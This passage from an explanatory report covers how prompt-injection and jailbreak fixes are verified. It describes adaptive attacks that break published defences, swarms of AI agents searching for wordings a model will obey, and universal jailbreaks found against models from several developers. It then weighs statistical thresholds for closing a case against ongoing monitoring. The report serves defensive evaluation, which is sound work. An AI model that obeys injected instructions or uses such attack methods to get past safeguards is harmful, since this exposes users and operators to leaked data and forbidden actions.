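Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the distinction between the second and fourth rows. CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The best existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had not used during development. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces, so they didn't depend on the details of the original one.

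*The Attacker Moves Second*, which broke most of the 12 defences it examined, reports an even larger gap. The defence MetaSecAlign let through 2% of attacks on AgentDojo's fixed test and 96% when the attacks adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with several defences going from low attack success rates to as much as 50%. The low rates cover 420 cases, while the higher ones come from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the choice of cases explains part of that gap.

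Some defences do withstand repeated attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. In one system, a filter in the application's code checked each answer before the user received it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. The success rate would be below 0.02% if those attacks were independent, but they weren't, because the attacker learned from earlier rounds. The task also suits a filter, since software can search for a known secret more easily than it can recognise a bad decision.

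Human attacks also become a fixed test once somebody records them. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

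Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether those models were secure. They built 100 scenarios in which a model had to ignore an instruction in the data it was reading. Up to 16 AI agents searched for a wording the model would obey, shared what they learned and made at most 320 tries per scenario. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87 scenarios when the attackers had 150 tries and in 66 when they had all 320.

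These results came from attackers that also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. In the same comparison, three weaker Gemini models attacked it with 150 tries per scenario and failed in all 100 scenarios. A tester with only those weaker attackers might have claimed an attack success rate below 3%, when a stronger attacker could reach 13%. The statistical limit applies only to attackers like those tested, and each new generation of models brings better attackers.

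The study probably overstates the danger to Google's customers, because the researchers switched off the protections outside the model. The injected instructions were also for harmless actions, and a model might be less likely to follow harmful ones. Even so, the results undermine any claim that a low success rate for old attacks proves a lasting repair.

### What developers have published

OpenAI has published before-and-after results for one universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, an attack that works for many forbidden requests without redesign. OpenAI measured it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak did not noticeably reduce the model's capability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and 0% after further changes.

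The upper limit a retest can put on a jailbreak's true success rate depends on the number of independent tasks, and a result for one jailbreak can't show that others fail. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. The institute's testers could see how the safeguards classified each message, which real attackers can't, so an outsider would probably need longer.

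An independent tester can't always confirm that a fix worked. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that the institute had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

Whether Anthropic could sell Fable 5 depended on repairing a flaw. Before the model's release on 9 June 2026, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic. Three days after the release, the US government banned access for foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended the model for everybody because it couldn't check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits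 GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the ban to a cybersecurity jailbreak that Anthropic has since addressed.

The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic admitted the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is valuable, but this description doesn't include a rate that other testers could compare with their own.

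### Close at an agreed rate, or keep monitoring?

An operator can close the case once tests support an agreed success rate, or keep it open indefinitely and watch for new attacks.

| | Close at an agreed rate | Never close, and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | No successes in an agreed number of independent trials, plus adaptive campaigns | Regular new attacks, logs and reports from users |
| Main advantage | Everybody knows when the work is complete | A new attack can prompt a new repair |
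| Main weakness | A better attacker can make the result out of date | Nobody can show that an order has been met |
| Suits | One named flaw in one deployment | Broad weaknesses such as prompt injection |

The agreed rate should reflect how often attackers can try and how much harm one success would do. If a company expects 100 attempts and accepts a 5% chance that any of them succeeds, p must be below about 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 5,800 trials in which no attack succeeds, or 58 for every attempt the company expects.

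Kaur offers a way to take into account how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "safe" means 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 clean trials. If both rates are ten times lower, it needs about 9,200. Much rarer failures would require more trials than anyone could reasonably run, so the regulator would need another kind of evidence.

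A threshold is useful in practice because without one, no result can satisfy a deadline, and a team with hundreds of permanently open cases will have trouble telling which ones need work. Fixing the rate in advance also stops a developer from deciding after the test what counts as good enough.

The argument for monitoring is that a test result can quickly become outdated. The provider may change the model, the operator may add a tool, and attackers may get better software. Waymo's taxis kept passing school buses after the company had reported its recall remedy complete, in at least one case for a different reason. OpenAI automatically searches for jailbreaks while its models are in use, and says it reproduces, mitigates and retests the ones people report.

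Regular testing can also find rare failures that one retest would probably miss. If an attack works 0.2% of the time, 300 independent trials have a 45% chance of revealing it. Repeating the test monthly for six months, with new attacks each time, raises the chance to 97%. But monitoring can miss an attack that leaves no obvious trace, and a small firm may not be able to pay for testers every month.

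A threshold is the better rule for closing a case, provided the case is narrow. The insurance company can close "the claims assistant sends files to strangers" for one model version with one set of tools, and reopen it if the model or tools change or a new attack works. Monitoring should continue as a separate duty with its own budget, so that it doesn't keep every old case open. Where a single successful attack would be disastrous, neither rule is enough, and the operator should remove the permission that makes the attack possible.
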